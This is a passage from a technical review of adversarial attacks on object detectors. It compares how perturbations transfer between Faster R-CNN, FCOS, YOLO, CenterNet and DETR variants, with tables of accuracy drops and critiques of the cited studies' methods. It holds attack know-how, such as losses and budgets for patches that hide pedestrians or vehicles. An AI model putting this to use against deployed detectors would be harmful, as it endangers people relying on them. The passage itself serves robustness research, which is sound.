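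The rest of the design and the training recipe seem to matter more. One of the 48 detectors is a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 whose layers for combining feature maps between the backbone and the head differ from the standard version's. It was also trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) instead of the usual 12, on differently cropped images. ACTIVE lowered the COCO average over IoU thresholds by 40% for this version and 80% for the standard one. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes helped, but both versions have an RPN, the same kind of second stage and the same backbone.

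Replacing RetinaNet's ResNet-50 backbone with PVT, a transformer, changed the drop only slightly, from 59% to 57%. With EfficientNet the drop was 43%, but that version was also trained on larger image crops.

The choice of metric can change how detectors rank. Lian and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of vehicles found, which ACTIVE lowers by 5% for DAB-DETR and 68% for Faster R-CNN. It lowers mAP by similar amounts for the two, 77% and 82%. This is likely because DETR-style detectors return a fixed number of boxes regardless of confidence. A low-confidence box on a vehicle still counts towards recall, but many false boxes may rank above it, which lowers mAP.

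Textures on pedestrians were much less effective, and most attacks lowered recall by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues covered the simulated person's whole surface with one such texture, the invisibility cloak pattern from Wu and colleagues. It lowered mAP by 13% on Faster R-CNN, 16% on DETR and 4% on YOLOv8. Random noise lowered mAP by 10% on DETR and 3% on YOLOv8, so most of the drop on those two detectors did not depend on the adversarial pattern.

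## Transfer between Faster R-CNN and anchor-free detectors

If attacks depend on anchors, perturbations from Faster R-CNN should do less damage to an anchor-free detector such as FCOS than to an anchor-based one with the same backbone.

### What removing anchors changes

There is good reason to doubt that anchors matter much. In *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019) compared FCOS with RetinaNet, using the same ResNet-50 backbone, images, input size and training schedule. They reduced RetinaNet's usual nine anchors per position to one square anchor. This version scored 32.5 average precision on COCO, while FCOS scored 37.8. Adding improvements unrelated to anchors, such as a better loss for box positions and the centre-ness score, raised RetinaNet's score to 37.0, which closed most of the gap.

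Two differences remained. RetinaNet finds a box by adjusting an anchor, while FCOS predicts the distances from a point to the box's four sides. The detectors also use different rules to decide which positions learn to detect an object. RetinaNet goes by the IoU between anchor and object. FCOS takes positions inside the object's box and uses the object's size to choose a feature map. Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations:

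| Rule for assigning training samples | Box predicted from an anchor | Box predicted from a point |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Position and size | 37.8 | 37.8 |

The assignment rule accounts for the whole remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues designed a better rule, Adaptive Training Sample Selection (ATSS), which sets a separate IoU threshold for each object. With ATSS, RetinaNet scored 39.2 using nine anchors per position and 39.3 using one.

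These scores measure accuracy on clean images, and two equally accurate detectors could still have different weaknesses. But a detector uses the anchor only when it converts its outputs into boxes. Before that step, the improved one-anchor RetinaNet and FCOS run the same kinds of layers, so the gradient of an attack on their class scores follows much the same path in both. If attacks transfer differently to the two detectors, the most likely cause is the assignment rule, which determines where on an object the detector learns to give high scores.

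The argument covers detectors like FCOS. Zhang and colleagues put CornerNet and CenterNet in a separate group because these detectors locate particular points, such as an object's corners or centre, and work less like anchor-based detectors than FCOS does.

### From Faster R-CNN to FCOS, ATSS and YOLOv3

In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) crafted perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and tested them on three other detectors, using 100 COCO images. One of the three was trained with the ATSS rule, and detectors of this design normally keep one anchor per position.

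They used three existing attacks. Dispersion Reduction is the DR attack from the TransRPN comparison, applied here to the detector's own backbone. DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM attack the loss on the boxes and add a step meant to improve transfer: DI-FGSM randomly resizes the image during the attack, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact alignment. The scores are COCO averages, with the relative drop in brackets:

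| Attack on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | FCOS | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Dispersion Reduction | 0.05 (90%) | 0.51 (6%) | 0.51 (6%) | 0.43 (4%) |
| DI-FGSM | 0.01 (98%) | 0.48 (11%) | 0.48 (11%) | 0.43 (4%) |
| TI-FGSM | 0.02 (96%) | 0.39 (28%) | 0.42 (22%) | 0.40 (11%) |

All three attacks nearly eliminate the source detector's accuracy but transfer poorly. The anchor-free FCOS loses as much accuracy as ATSS under two of them and slightly less under the third. YOLOv3 has anchors and loses the least under all three, so having anchors doesn't make a detector more vulnerable here. YOLOv3 also has a Darknet-53 backbone and usually a smaller input, and either could explain its smaller loss.

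Dispersion Reduction's result is surprising given that TransRPN's feature loss on a ResNet-50 RPN reduced a YOLOv3's performance by 58%. Attacking features is evidently not enough by itself to make a perturbation transfer.

It is unclear whether FCOS shares the source's backbone. Liang, Wu and colleagues list ResNet-50 for FCOS and give no backbone for ATSS. A later paper from an overlapping team, *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022), reprints the clean and attacked scores for both detectors but lists ResNeXt-101 for FCOS and ResNet-101 for ATSS. If the later list is right, neither target has the source's exact backbone, although all three backbones belong to the ResNet family.

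### All four detectors as sources

Liang, Wu and colleagues also crafted perturbations on each of the four detectors with a method that searches for damaging patterns using only the detector's output. They then tested every set of images on every detector:

| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | FCOS | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.21 (59%) | 0.30 (44%) | 0.27 (50%) | 0.22 (51%) |
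| ATSS | 0.26 (49%) | 0.20 (63%) | 0.28 (48%) | 0.24 (47%) |
| FCOS | 0.28 (45%) | 0.35 (35%) | 0.23 (57%) | 0.16 (64%) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.32 (37%) | 0.36 (33%) | 0.35 (35%) | 0.24 (47%) |

Faster R-CNN and FCOS are equally vulnerable in this experiment. Perturbations from the other three detectors remove an average of 44% from each. The two are also nearly equally effective as sources. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN remove an average of 49% from the other detectors, and those from FCOS remove 48%.

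Liang, Wu and colleagues call YOLOv3 the easiest detector to attack. It loses 54% on average to perturbations from other detectors, and those from FCOS and Faster R-CNN damage it more than its own do. Yet it was the hardest target for the three gradient attacks. This may be because the search method builds its perturbations from coarse rectangular blocks, which should survive shrinking better than fine detail. The experiment has no control with random blocks, so some of the damage may not depend on the source detector.

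The score for FCOS perturbations on ATSS also looks doubtful. In the detailed results, ATSS scores higher on small objects after this attack (0.36) than on clean images (0.32). At an IoU threshold of 0.5, FCOS perturbations lower ATSS's score by 49% and Faster R-CNN perturbations lower it by 36%, but the table ranks the two in the opposite order.

### Nine targets and three source backbones

Liang, Li and colleagues tested perturbations from each of three source detectors on nine detectors. The sources were Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, SSD with VGG-16, and GFL, a one-stage detector closely related to ATSS. The results appear in a chart without exact scores, so relative drops can't be calculated.

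They report that perturbations work well between detectors of the same type and that those from ResNet-based sources can attack most detectors. By "type" they probably mean the backbone, since they sort detectors that way and say elsewhere that transfer is easier between detectors with the same backbone structure. These are the backbones of the targets:

| Target | Backbone | Relation to Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 |
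|---|---|---|
| ATSS | ResNet-101 | Deeper version |
| FCOS | ResNeXt-101 | Deeper variant |
| CenterNet | ResNet-18 | Shallower version |
| Cascade R-CNN, FreeAnchor | ResNet, depth not given | Same family, possibly identical |
| GFL | ResNeXt-101 with deformable convolutions | Modified variant |
| DetectoRS | Modified ResNet | Modified variant |
| YOLOX | YOLOX's own small network | Unrelated |
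| DETR | Not given, usually ResNet-50 | Possibly identical |

None of the three anchor-free targets (FCOS, CenterNet and YOLOX) has exactly the same backbone as the source, and no target uses SSD's VGG-16. Perturbations from ResNet-based sources may therefore transfer to most targets because most targets have a ResNet-like backbone. Liang, Li and colleagues surveyed more than 40 detectors and found that over 80% have such a backbone. SSD also differs from Faster R-CNN in its head and input size, which could also explain a difference in how well their perturbations transfer.

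They also varied the number of attack steps on Faster R-CNN and measured transfer to two anchor-free detectors, YOLOX and CentripetalNet. Transfer was best at about 20 steps and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting to Faster R-CNN.

### From CenterNet to Faster R-CNN

CenterNet produces a heatmap for each class, with one score for each 4×4 block of pixels. A high score marks the centre of an object, and the network predicts the size of the box at that point. In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) first tried to hide objects by attacking only the points that CenterNet had detected. This barely reduced mAP, because neighbouring points then produced almost the same box, or new centres appeared on the upper and lower halves of a person.

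This is the next-best-box problem that Wu and colleagues described for anchor-based detectors, so it comes from dense prediction rather than from anchors. Liao and colleagues solve it similarly, by attacking every point with a score above 0.1, although CenterNet normally reports only those above 0.3. For each class they sum the loss over these points, and they combine the gradients of all classes in one step. A dense version changes nearly every pixel within an L∞ budget of 5% of the maximum value (about 13 on the 0–255 scale), while a sparse version changes fewer than 1% of the pixels.

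They saved the altered images as JPEG files before testing them, as an attacker might have to. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC, with DAG on Faster R-CNN for comparison:

| Perturbation from | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, DLA-34 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| CenterNet ResNet-18, dense | 0.10 (85%) | 0.62 (19%) | 0.65 (14%) | 0.61 (14%) | 0.72 (6%) |
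| CenterNet DLA-34, dense | 0.50 (25%) | 0.07 (91%) | 0.62 (18%) | 0.53 (25%) | 0.67 (13%) |
| CenterNet ResNet-18, sparse | 0.31 (54%) | 0.62 (19%) | 0.61 (20%) | 0.55 (23%) | 0.70 (9%) |
| CenterNet DLA-34, sparse | 0.42 (37%) | 0.41 (47%) | 0.53 (30%) | 0.44 (38%) | 0.62 (19%) |
| Faster R-CNN, DAG | 0.65 (3%) | 0.75 (3%) | 0.74 (3%) | 0.60 (15%) | 0.76 (1%) |

Faster R-CNN loses about as much performance as a CenterNet whose backbone differs from the source model's. For example, the dense perturbation made on the DLA-34 CenterNet reduces performance by 25% on Faster R-CNN and by 18% to 25% on the other two CenterNets. Once the backbone has changed, also changing the head and adding anchors and an RPN does not measurably weaken the attack.

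SSD300 is more resistant to the transferred perturbations. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* that this is because it relies less on the points that matter most in CenterNet's heatmap. Resizing is a simpler explanation, since they crafted the perturbations at 512×512 pixels and SSD300 has to shrink them.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from Faster R-CNN to CenterNet, looks far weaker, but much of the difference comes from compression. DAG left Faster R-CNN at 0.05 mAP before compression and 0.60 after it, so little of the attack remained to transfer. Liao and colleagues divide the target's relative drop in mAP by the source's, both measured after compression. The ratio is 0.16 to 0.19 for DAG on the three CenterNets and 0.17 for the dense ResNet-18 perturbation on Faster R-CNN, so transfer is about equal in both directions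 by this measure. Xie, Hu and colleagues later divided by the source's drop before compression, which lowered DAG's ratio on the DLA-34 CenterNet from 0.16 to 0.03.

*Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) says DAG transfers poorly because it attacks one proposal at a time, but DAG attacks many at once.

On COCO, transfer depends heavily on the source detector's backbone. Dense perturbations from the DLA-34 CenterNet reduce the accuracy of two other CenterNets and CornerNet, which finds objects by their corners and has an Hourglass backbone, by 66% to 70%. Perturbations from the ResNet-18 CenterNet reduce the accuracy of the other two CenterNets and CornerNet by only 12% to 24%, although the head and the attack are the same. Similarity between backbones doesn't explain the difference, because the ResNet-101 CenterNet loses 68%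 with the DLA-34 source but only 24% with the ResNet-18 source, whose backbone is more like its own. Liao and colleagues think DLA-34 is the better source because it detects objects more accurately and its heatmaps concentrate more tightly on them.

### Both directions with larger perturbations

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) covers both directions with a newer anchor-free detector, YOLOv8. The attack raises the detector's whole loss but changes only pixels inside the predicted boxes. It has no L∞ budget and stops when the image's overall distortion or the attack's success rate reaches a chosen level. These are COCO scores for four of the eight detectors:

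| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | YOLOv8m | YOLOv8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.90 | 22.90 | 36.98 | 40.02 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 (>99%) | 0.60 (97%) | 10.51 (72%) | 13.96 (65%) |
| RetinaNet | 2.10 (92%) | 0.30 (99%) | 14.22 (62%) | 18.01 (55%) |
| YOLOv8m | 7.03 (75%) | 5.01 (78%) | 0.02 (>99%) | 15.32 (62%) |
| YOLOv8x | 5.32 (81%) | 3.58 (84%) | 5.47 (85%) | 0.05 (>99%) |

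Adversarial perturbations crafted on either Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet nearly eliminate the other's accuracy, even though the two detectors have different heads. Both use anchors and a ResNet-50 backbone, while YOLOv8 uses neither, so either difference could explain why YOLOv8 is less affected.

Transfer also depends on model size. Perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN reduce the performance of the smallest YOLOv8 by 85% and the largest by 65%, although both are anchor-free. Perturbations generated on the medium YOLOv8 damage Faster R-CNN more than they damage the largest YOLOv8.

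Perturbations generated on larger YOLOv8 models transfer better, but they also distort the image more. In one example image, the correlation between the original and the altered version was 0.9996 for the smallest model and 0.9436 for the largest, YOLOv8x. The extra distortion may explain part of YOLOv8x's better transfer.

The PASCAL VOC results in the same paper are harder to believe. Perturbations from the smallest YOLOv8 model reduce the largest model's performance by 98% on VOC but only 26% on COCO, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

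### With the backbone matched

*Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020) tests transfer to two anchor-based detectors with the same ResNet-101 backbone, the one-stage RetinaNet and the two-stage Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes several times. Chen, He and colleagues crafted perturbations on YOLOv3 with an L∞ budget of 16. Their attack disrupts the relevance map, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the detector's class scores. The basic attack reduced accuracy by 48% on RetinaNet and 47% on Cascade R-CNN, and a stronger version reduced it by 57% and 55%. The RPN and the second stage therefore made almost no difference to how well the attack transferred.

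No equally clean comparison exists here for anchor-free targets. Liang, Wu and colleagues list a ResNet-50 backbone for FCOS. If that is correct, FCOS shared the source's backbone and still lost only 6% to 22% to the gradient attacks, but ATSS, with anchors, lost about as much. In the driving simulator of Lian and colleagues, the anchor-free FoveaBox lost slightly more to the ACTIVE camouflage than RetinaNet did, with ResNet-50 in both. The posters and shirts of Wu and colleagues produced opposite results for FCOS. With matched backbones, anchor-free targets therefore don't appear more resistant than anchor-based ones, though these experiments could miss a small advantage. The four detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained on one recipe would make a much better test, because an attacker could change the anchor and the assignment rule separately.

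The CenterNet attack is weaker evidence that dense heads cause transfer than it seems. It shows that dense detectors share a defence, which is to fall back on the next-best box, but not that a perturbation that suppresses every candidate on one detector will do so on another. Transfer among detectors with dense heads, counting the RPN as one, ranges from almost none to almost complete, so a dense head is not sufficient for strong transfer. Testing whether it helps at all requires comparison with detectors that lack one, such as DETR.

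## Perturbations crafted on DETR

DETR has no dense head, so it can show whether perturbations weaken when they transfer between set-based decoding and dense prediction. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) crafted perturbations on four versions of DETR and tested them on the other versions and on a Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the perturbations transfer well among DETRs but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN. The size of this gap depends heavily on the attack and the measure of transfer.

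### Four DETRs and one Faster R-CNN

Two of the four DETRs have a ResNet-50 (R50) backbone and two have a deeper ResNet-101 (R101), each in a standard and a "DC5" version. DC5 changes the last stage of the backbone to double the resolution of its feature map. The Faster R-CNN is an R50-FPN, so it has the same type of backbone as two of the DETRs.

Nazeri and colleagues used the 5,000 validation images of COCO and 1,871 street scenes from KITTI, a dataset for autonomous driving. For KITTI, they retrained all five detectors for 25 epochs on the other labelled images.

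They adapted three attacks on image classifiers, all aimed at DETR's class predictions and not its boxes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the classification loss. In the transfer tests, ε was 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale. PGD took ten steps of about 8 within an L∞ budget of 10. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed budget. It searches for a small perturbation that causes a wrong label by minimising

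$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x_{\text{adv}})$$

The first term measures the distortion, f falls as a wrong class overtakes the true one, and c sets the balance between them. The transfer tests used c = 3 and 200 steps.

This table gives the transfer rates for perturbations from DETR-R50, meaning the AP lost by the target divided by the AP lost by DETR-R50:

| Dataset and attack | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
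|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FGSM | 96.8% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| COCO, PGD | 109.0% | 106.2% | 109.3% | 54.8% |
| COCO, C&W | 99.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| KITTI, FGSM | 77.9% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 84.1% |
| KITTI, PGD | 92.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 77.6% |
| KITTI, C&W | 88.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% |

The PGD results on COCO show the clearest difference between the families. Some rates exceed 100% partly because the other DETRs start with a higher AP than DETR-R50 and can therefore lose more. The PGD perturbations removed 77% of DETR-R50's AP and 79% to 82% of the other DETRs' AP. PGD attacks crafted directly on those three detectors removed 78% to 80%, so an attacker gained almost nothing from access to the exact DETR under attack.

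Transfer between the DETRs is far stronger than between the two YOLOv3s that Winter and colleagues compared, where the target lost 22%. Set-based decoding may be the reason, but Carion and colleagues also designed all four DETRs and trained them on the same images with much the same recipe, while the two YOLOv3s came from different codebases.

### Why FGSM's transfer rate is misleading

Nazeri and colleagues report that FGSM transfers best from DETR to Faster R-CNN. They suggest that a one-step attack relies less on gradients specific to DETR, which might make it useful against detectors that the attacker can't access. FGSM's lead over C&W is only 0.2 percentage points from DETR-R50 on COCO, but it is larger for some other sources.

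Multiplying each transfer rate by the source's loss gives the AP that Faster R-CNN lost on COCO:

| Attack on DETR-R50 | AP lost by DETR-R50 | Transfer rate | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.127 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| PGD | 0.325 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| C&W | 0.315 | 66.7% | 0.210 |

Among attacks crafted on DETR-R50, FGSM does the least damage to Faster R-CNN, and C&W does about two and a half times as much. C&W also lowers Faster R-CNN's AP more than FGSM does when the source is any of the other three DETRs, on both datasets. FGSM's transfer rate is high because its denominator, the damage to DETR-R50, is small. FGSM is weak even though it changes pixels by more than PGD's budget allows.

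A small denominator also magnifies any damage unrelated to the perturbation's pattern. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that random noise with an L∞ budget of 8 lowered DETR-R50's COCO score from 42.1 to 39.9, or by 0.022 on the scale used above. If noise lowered Faster R-CNN's score by the same amount, it would account for 17 percentage points of FGSM's transfer rate but only 7 points of PGD's. Nazeri and colleagues report no noise control, so the true share is unknown.

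The most extreme case is on KITTI, where FGSM perturbations crafted on DETR-R50-DC5 transferred to Faster R-CNN at 105.9%. Faster R-CNN lost 0.186 AP, slightly more than the 0.176 that DETR-R50-DC5 lost. But Faster R-CNN started with a higher AP (0.553 compared with 0.352), so it lost 34% of its AP while DETR-R50-DC5 lost 50%.

### The family gap in relative terms

The next table shows the transfer rates from DETR-R50 as relative drops. Nazeri and colleagues don't give Faster R-CNN's clean AP on COCO, so its three COCO values are estimates based on the detector's typical clean AP of 0.37 to 0.40.

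| Target | COCO, FGSM | COCO, PGD | COCO, C&W | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | KITTI, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 (source) | 30% | 77% | 75% | 57% | 88% | 86% |
| DETR-R50-DC5 | 28% | 82% | 72% | 48% | 88% | 82% |
| DETR-R101 | 21% | 79% | 65% | 43% | 87% | 78% |
| DETR-R101-DC5 | 18% | 79% | 56% | 34% | 86% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN | about 22% | about 46% | about 55% | 33% | 47% | 43% |

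PGD perturbations crafted on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone lose almost none of their effect on DETR-R101, but nearly half of it on Faster R-CNN. This is good evidence that something other than the exact backbone matters, because Faster R-CNN also uses ResNet-50 and DETR-R101 doesn't.

The other attacks don't fully support that conclusion. FGSM perturbations degrade Faster R-CNN on COCO about as much as they degrade the two DETRs with ResNet-101. C&W perturbations degrade it about as much as DETR-R101-DC5 on COCO, but much less than any DETR on KITTI. The number of steps doesn't explain why PGD shows the widest gap on COCO, since C&W takes twenty times as many.

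Under PGD, the two datasets also differ much less in relative AP drop than in transfer rate. The transfer rate to Faster R-CNN rises from 54.8% on COCO to 77.6% on KITTI, but its relative drop is about the same on both. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that the higher rate reflects a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the retrained Faster R-CNN is very accurate on KITTI. A simpler explanation is that a detector with a score of 0.553 has more AP to lose.

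A drop of nearly half is also large compared with most earlier results. It is close to the 47% drop that TOG perturbations from SSD512 caused in a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN, the largest for that detector from any one-stage source. The comparison is rough because the COCO average also penalises small shifts in the boxes. Even so, transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN looks limited mainly when compared with the almost complete transfer among the DETRs.

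The detectors in the experiment also differ in more than the head. DETR uses only the last feature map of its backbone, while R50-FPN combines maps from several stages, so a perturbation that ruins the last map may leave some of the earlier ones usable. The training recipes differ too, and DETR normally trains for far longer. Input size is a less likely cause because both designs usually enlarge images to a shorter side of about 800 pixels.

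Nazeri and colleagues tested only one detector outside the DETR family, a Faster R-CNN, and used it only as a target. They didn't craft perturbations on a second Faster R-CNN, so there is no baseline for how much AP the target loses to perturbations from its own family. If those perturbations also cut its AP by about half, the change of family would not have weakened the attack. Testing on YOLOv3 or FCOS would help show whether any resistance is specific to two-stage detectors or common to detectors with dense heads.

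### White-box attacks on DETR-style detectors

An attacker with full access can defeat DETR about as thoroughly as older detectors. AFOG, the attack for transformer-based detectors by Yahn, learns two things together, a perturbation P and a map A that sets how strongly to apply it at each pixel:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x + A \odot P\right)$$

The map A starts at 1 everywhere. At each step, AFOG adjusts both A and the perturbation P to make the detector's boxes and class labels worse, so the perturbation concentrates where it does the most damage. The attack uses ten steps and an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Adding the map improved the attack by 15% on average, so most of AFOG's strength comes from the ordinary gradient attack it builds on.

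Yahn tested twelve detection transformers on COCO. The table shows eight of them, and its last column covers a variant of AFOG that tries to make objects vanish. DINO is a later DETR-style detector, and EVA is a very large transformer backbone.

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 (90%) | 4.5 (89%) |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 (88%) | 5.1 (88%) |
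| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 (89%) | 1.5 (97%) |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 (89%) | 1.5 (97%) |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 (87%) | 2.4 (96%) |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 (80%) | 4.1 (93%) |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 (65%) | 1.6 (97%) |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 (59%) | 3.7 (94%) |

AFOG also removed at least 96% of the mAP of YOLOv3, SSD300 and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. The datasets and scoring rules differ, so the slightly smaller drops on transformers don't show that transformers are more robust. AlignDETR and DETA seem fairly resistant to the standard attack but collapse under the vanishing variant. A detector can therefore look robust only because the attack's loss function is poorly suited to it.

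These scores apply only if the perturbation reaches the network unchanged. In the resizing test by Winter and colleagues, AFOG's damage to DETR fell from 84% to 17%, even though the L∞ budget was nearly four times Yahn's. Because of this drop, they left AFOG out of their main benchmark.

The white-box results show that DETR's design doesn't protect it from an attacker who can alter the exact pixels the network receives. The resizing test suggests that AFOG would do much less damage if the attacker could only supply an image file, which the detector then resizes. Neither result shows how well DETR resists perturbations crafted on another detector. DETR could resist those well and still fail under a direct attack, because a direct attack can use DETR's own gradients.

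### What set-based decoding could contribute

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that attacks designed for convolutional detectors are weaker on transformers because transformers have no dense objectness map or NMS to attack. This could help explain why perturbations transfer poorly from dense detectors to DETR. But AFOG requires neither component because it attacks ordinary class and box predictions, so their absence doesn't protect DETR against all attacks.

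Competition between queries is one plausible reason perturbations might become less effective when transferred from DETR to Faster R-CNN. A perturbation might make DETR miss a dog by changing the prediction of the one query that detects it, as long as no other query then detects the dog. Faster R-CNN could still have many proposals that cover the dog, and any of them could produce a detection. Nazeri and colleagues didn't measure how many queries or proposals their perturbations changed, so this explanation is untested.

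One-to-one matching is a separate feature, and DETA, the detector from *NMS Strikes Back*, does not use it. DETA kept the highest mAP of the twelve detectors under the standard AFOG attack, although it should have been among the easiest targets if the matching made detectors harder to attack directly. But it collapsed under the vanishing variant, which suggests that neither result is strong evidence about matching. DETA also differs from DETR in its backbone and training. To test transfer, one would have to craft perturbations on Faster R-CNN and compare their effect on two detectors that differ only in the matching.

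**Losses at each decoder layer** give an attacker gradients that Faster R-CNN doesn't have. Nazeri and colleagues designed an attack that uses them. It first takes one small step to raise the classification loss at every decoder layer, then runs a version of C&W that also tries to make the boxes wrong at every layer. On COCO, the attack lowered the average precision of DETR-R50 from 0.420 to 0.084 and that of DETR-R101-DC5 from 0.449 to 0.034.

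The perturbations from DETR-R50 transferred to the other DETRs at rates of 87.1% to 99.5%, but to Faster R-CNN at only 43.5%. They lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about 0.146, compared with 0.210 for ordinary C&W, even though the new attack did slightly more damage to the source. Nazeri and colleagues expected this because Faster R-CNN has no such intermediate losses. Similarly, in the TransRPN experiments, adding a loss on the source's RPN outputs weakened transfer. However, the new attack also adds box losses and an initial step, and it uses a different value of c, so the decoder layers may not be the cause of the weaker transfer.

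Global attention is the clearest weakness specific to DETR. In the encoder, every position in the feature map has a key vector and a query vector, which is distinct from the decoder's object queries. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, so a position that draws heavily on one place has little weight left for the others.

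Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, exploited this with a small patch near the top-left corner of the image. Their loss raises the average score between all queries and the key i* under the patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here q_j is the query at position j, k is a key, n is the number of positions, and d is the dimension of the vectors. If the attack succeeds, positions across the image take their information from the patch instead of the objects.

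They applied this loss to the first encoder layer and tested it on 100 COCO images. The table gives the results for a patch of 64×64 pixels, which covers less than 0.64% of the image:

| Patch loss | DETR-R50 | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| Class scores | 34.91 (34%) | 17.67 (67%) | 31.76 (42%) | 34.71 (39%) |
| Attention | 29.52 (44%) | 15.03 (72%) | 2.05 (96%) | 10.18 (82%) |
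| Both | 21.03 (60%) | 7.34 (86%) | 2.07 (96%) | 4.19 (93%) |

The scores exclude boxes that mostly overlap the patch, so they don't simply reflect the patch hiding the objects underneath it. With ResNet-101, disrupting attention alone works far better than attacking the class scores. All four results are white-box, and Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test whether the patches transfer.

Their analysis also suggests why ordinary gradient attacks can underestimate DETR's weaknesses. When the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few positions, small changes to the attention scores barely affect the weights. In DETR's inner encoder layers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values they combine, so ordinary attacks treat attention as almost fixed. This could be why the gradient-based patches that Lapid and colleagues tried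 did so little to L-DETR, although they didn't check.

### Does attention explain transfer within the family?

Deformable DETR and DINO use deformable attention, in which each position takes information from only a few sampled points, so a single patch can't easily attract attention from every position. If global attention explained why perturbations transfer between DETR-style detectors, attacks that target it should fail on these two.

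Jayasundara and colleagues designed an attack that works on both kinds of attention. It finds the positions inside detected objects and pushes their attention scores towards a scrambled pattern, such as equal weight everywhere. It uses PGD with the same budget and number of steps as AFOG, and its loss contains no class or box predictions. The best version for each detector lowered DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97 and DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 to 1.44. They also tested transfer between DETR and DINO, both with ResNet-50:

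| Attack | From DETR to DINO | From DINO to DETR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49.2 | 42.1 |
| AFOG | 17.81 (64%) | 13.20 (69%) |
| Attention attack | 12.19 (75%) | 12.35 (71%) |

Perturbations designed to disrupt DETR's global attention remove 75% of DINO's mAP, even though DINO has no global attention. Strong transfer therefore doesn't require global attention in the target detector. Both detectors use set-based decoding and a ResNet-50 backbone, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these features on transfer.

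The backbone seems to play a large part. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked only the first encoder layer, DETR-R50 still fell to 3.60 mAP. That layer computes its attention scores directly from the backbone's output, so the perturbation can change those scores only by changing the backbone's features. The same changes might also degrade a Faster R-CNN with a similar ResNet-50, but Jayasundara and colleagues didn't test one.

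Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared losses on the encoder and the decoder more directly in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*. They trained patches on DETR to hide people and tested them on five other DETR-style detectors. Their baseline loss only raises the "background" score. A second loss increases the encoder's attention between the patch and the surrounding object. A third reduces the influence of the object queries relative to the image features in the decoder.

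The table gives the AP points lost on INRIA pedestrian photographs, with the relative drop in brackets:

| Patch loss | Anchor-DETR | DAB-DETR | Conditional DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7 (40%) | 26.4 (33%) | 38.3 (51%) | 36.5 (45%) | 16.7 (20%) |
| With decoder loss | 35.3 (44%) | 30.2 (38%) | 44.7 (60%) | 40.5 (50%) | 21.5 (25%) |
| With encoder loss | 56.4 (70%) | 61.2 (77%) | 55.5 (74%) | 49.3 (61%) | 33.6 (39%) |
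| With both | 64.4 (80%) | 60.4 (76%) | 68.5 (91%) | 56.6 (70%) | 38.5 (45%) |

The encoder loss improves transfer by an average of about 21 points, compared with 4 for the decoder loss. If set-based decoding were the main weakness these detectors share, attacking the decoder would probably transfer better than this. But the decoder loss is quite indirect, and a different decoder loss might transfer better. The experiment also has no neutral patch, so some of the baseline damage may come from covering part of each person.

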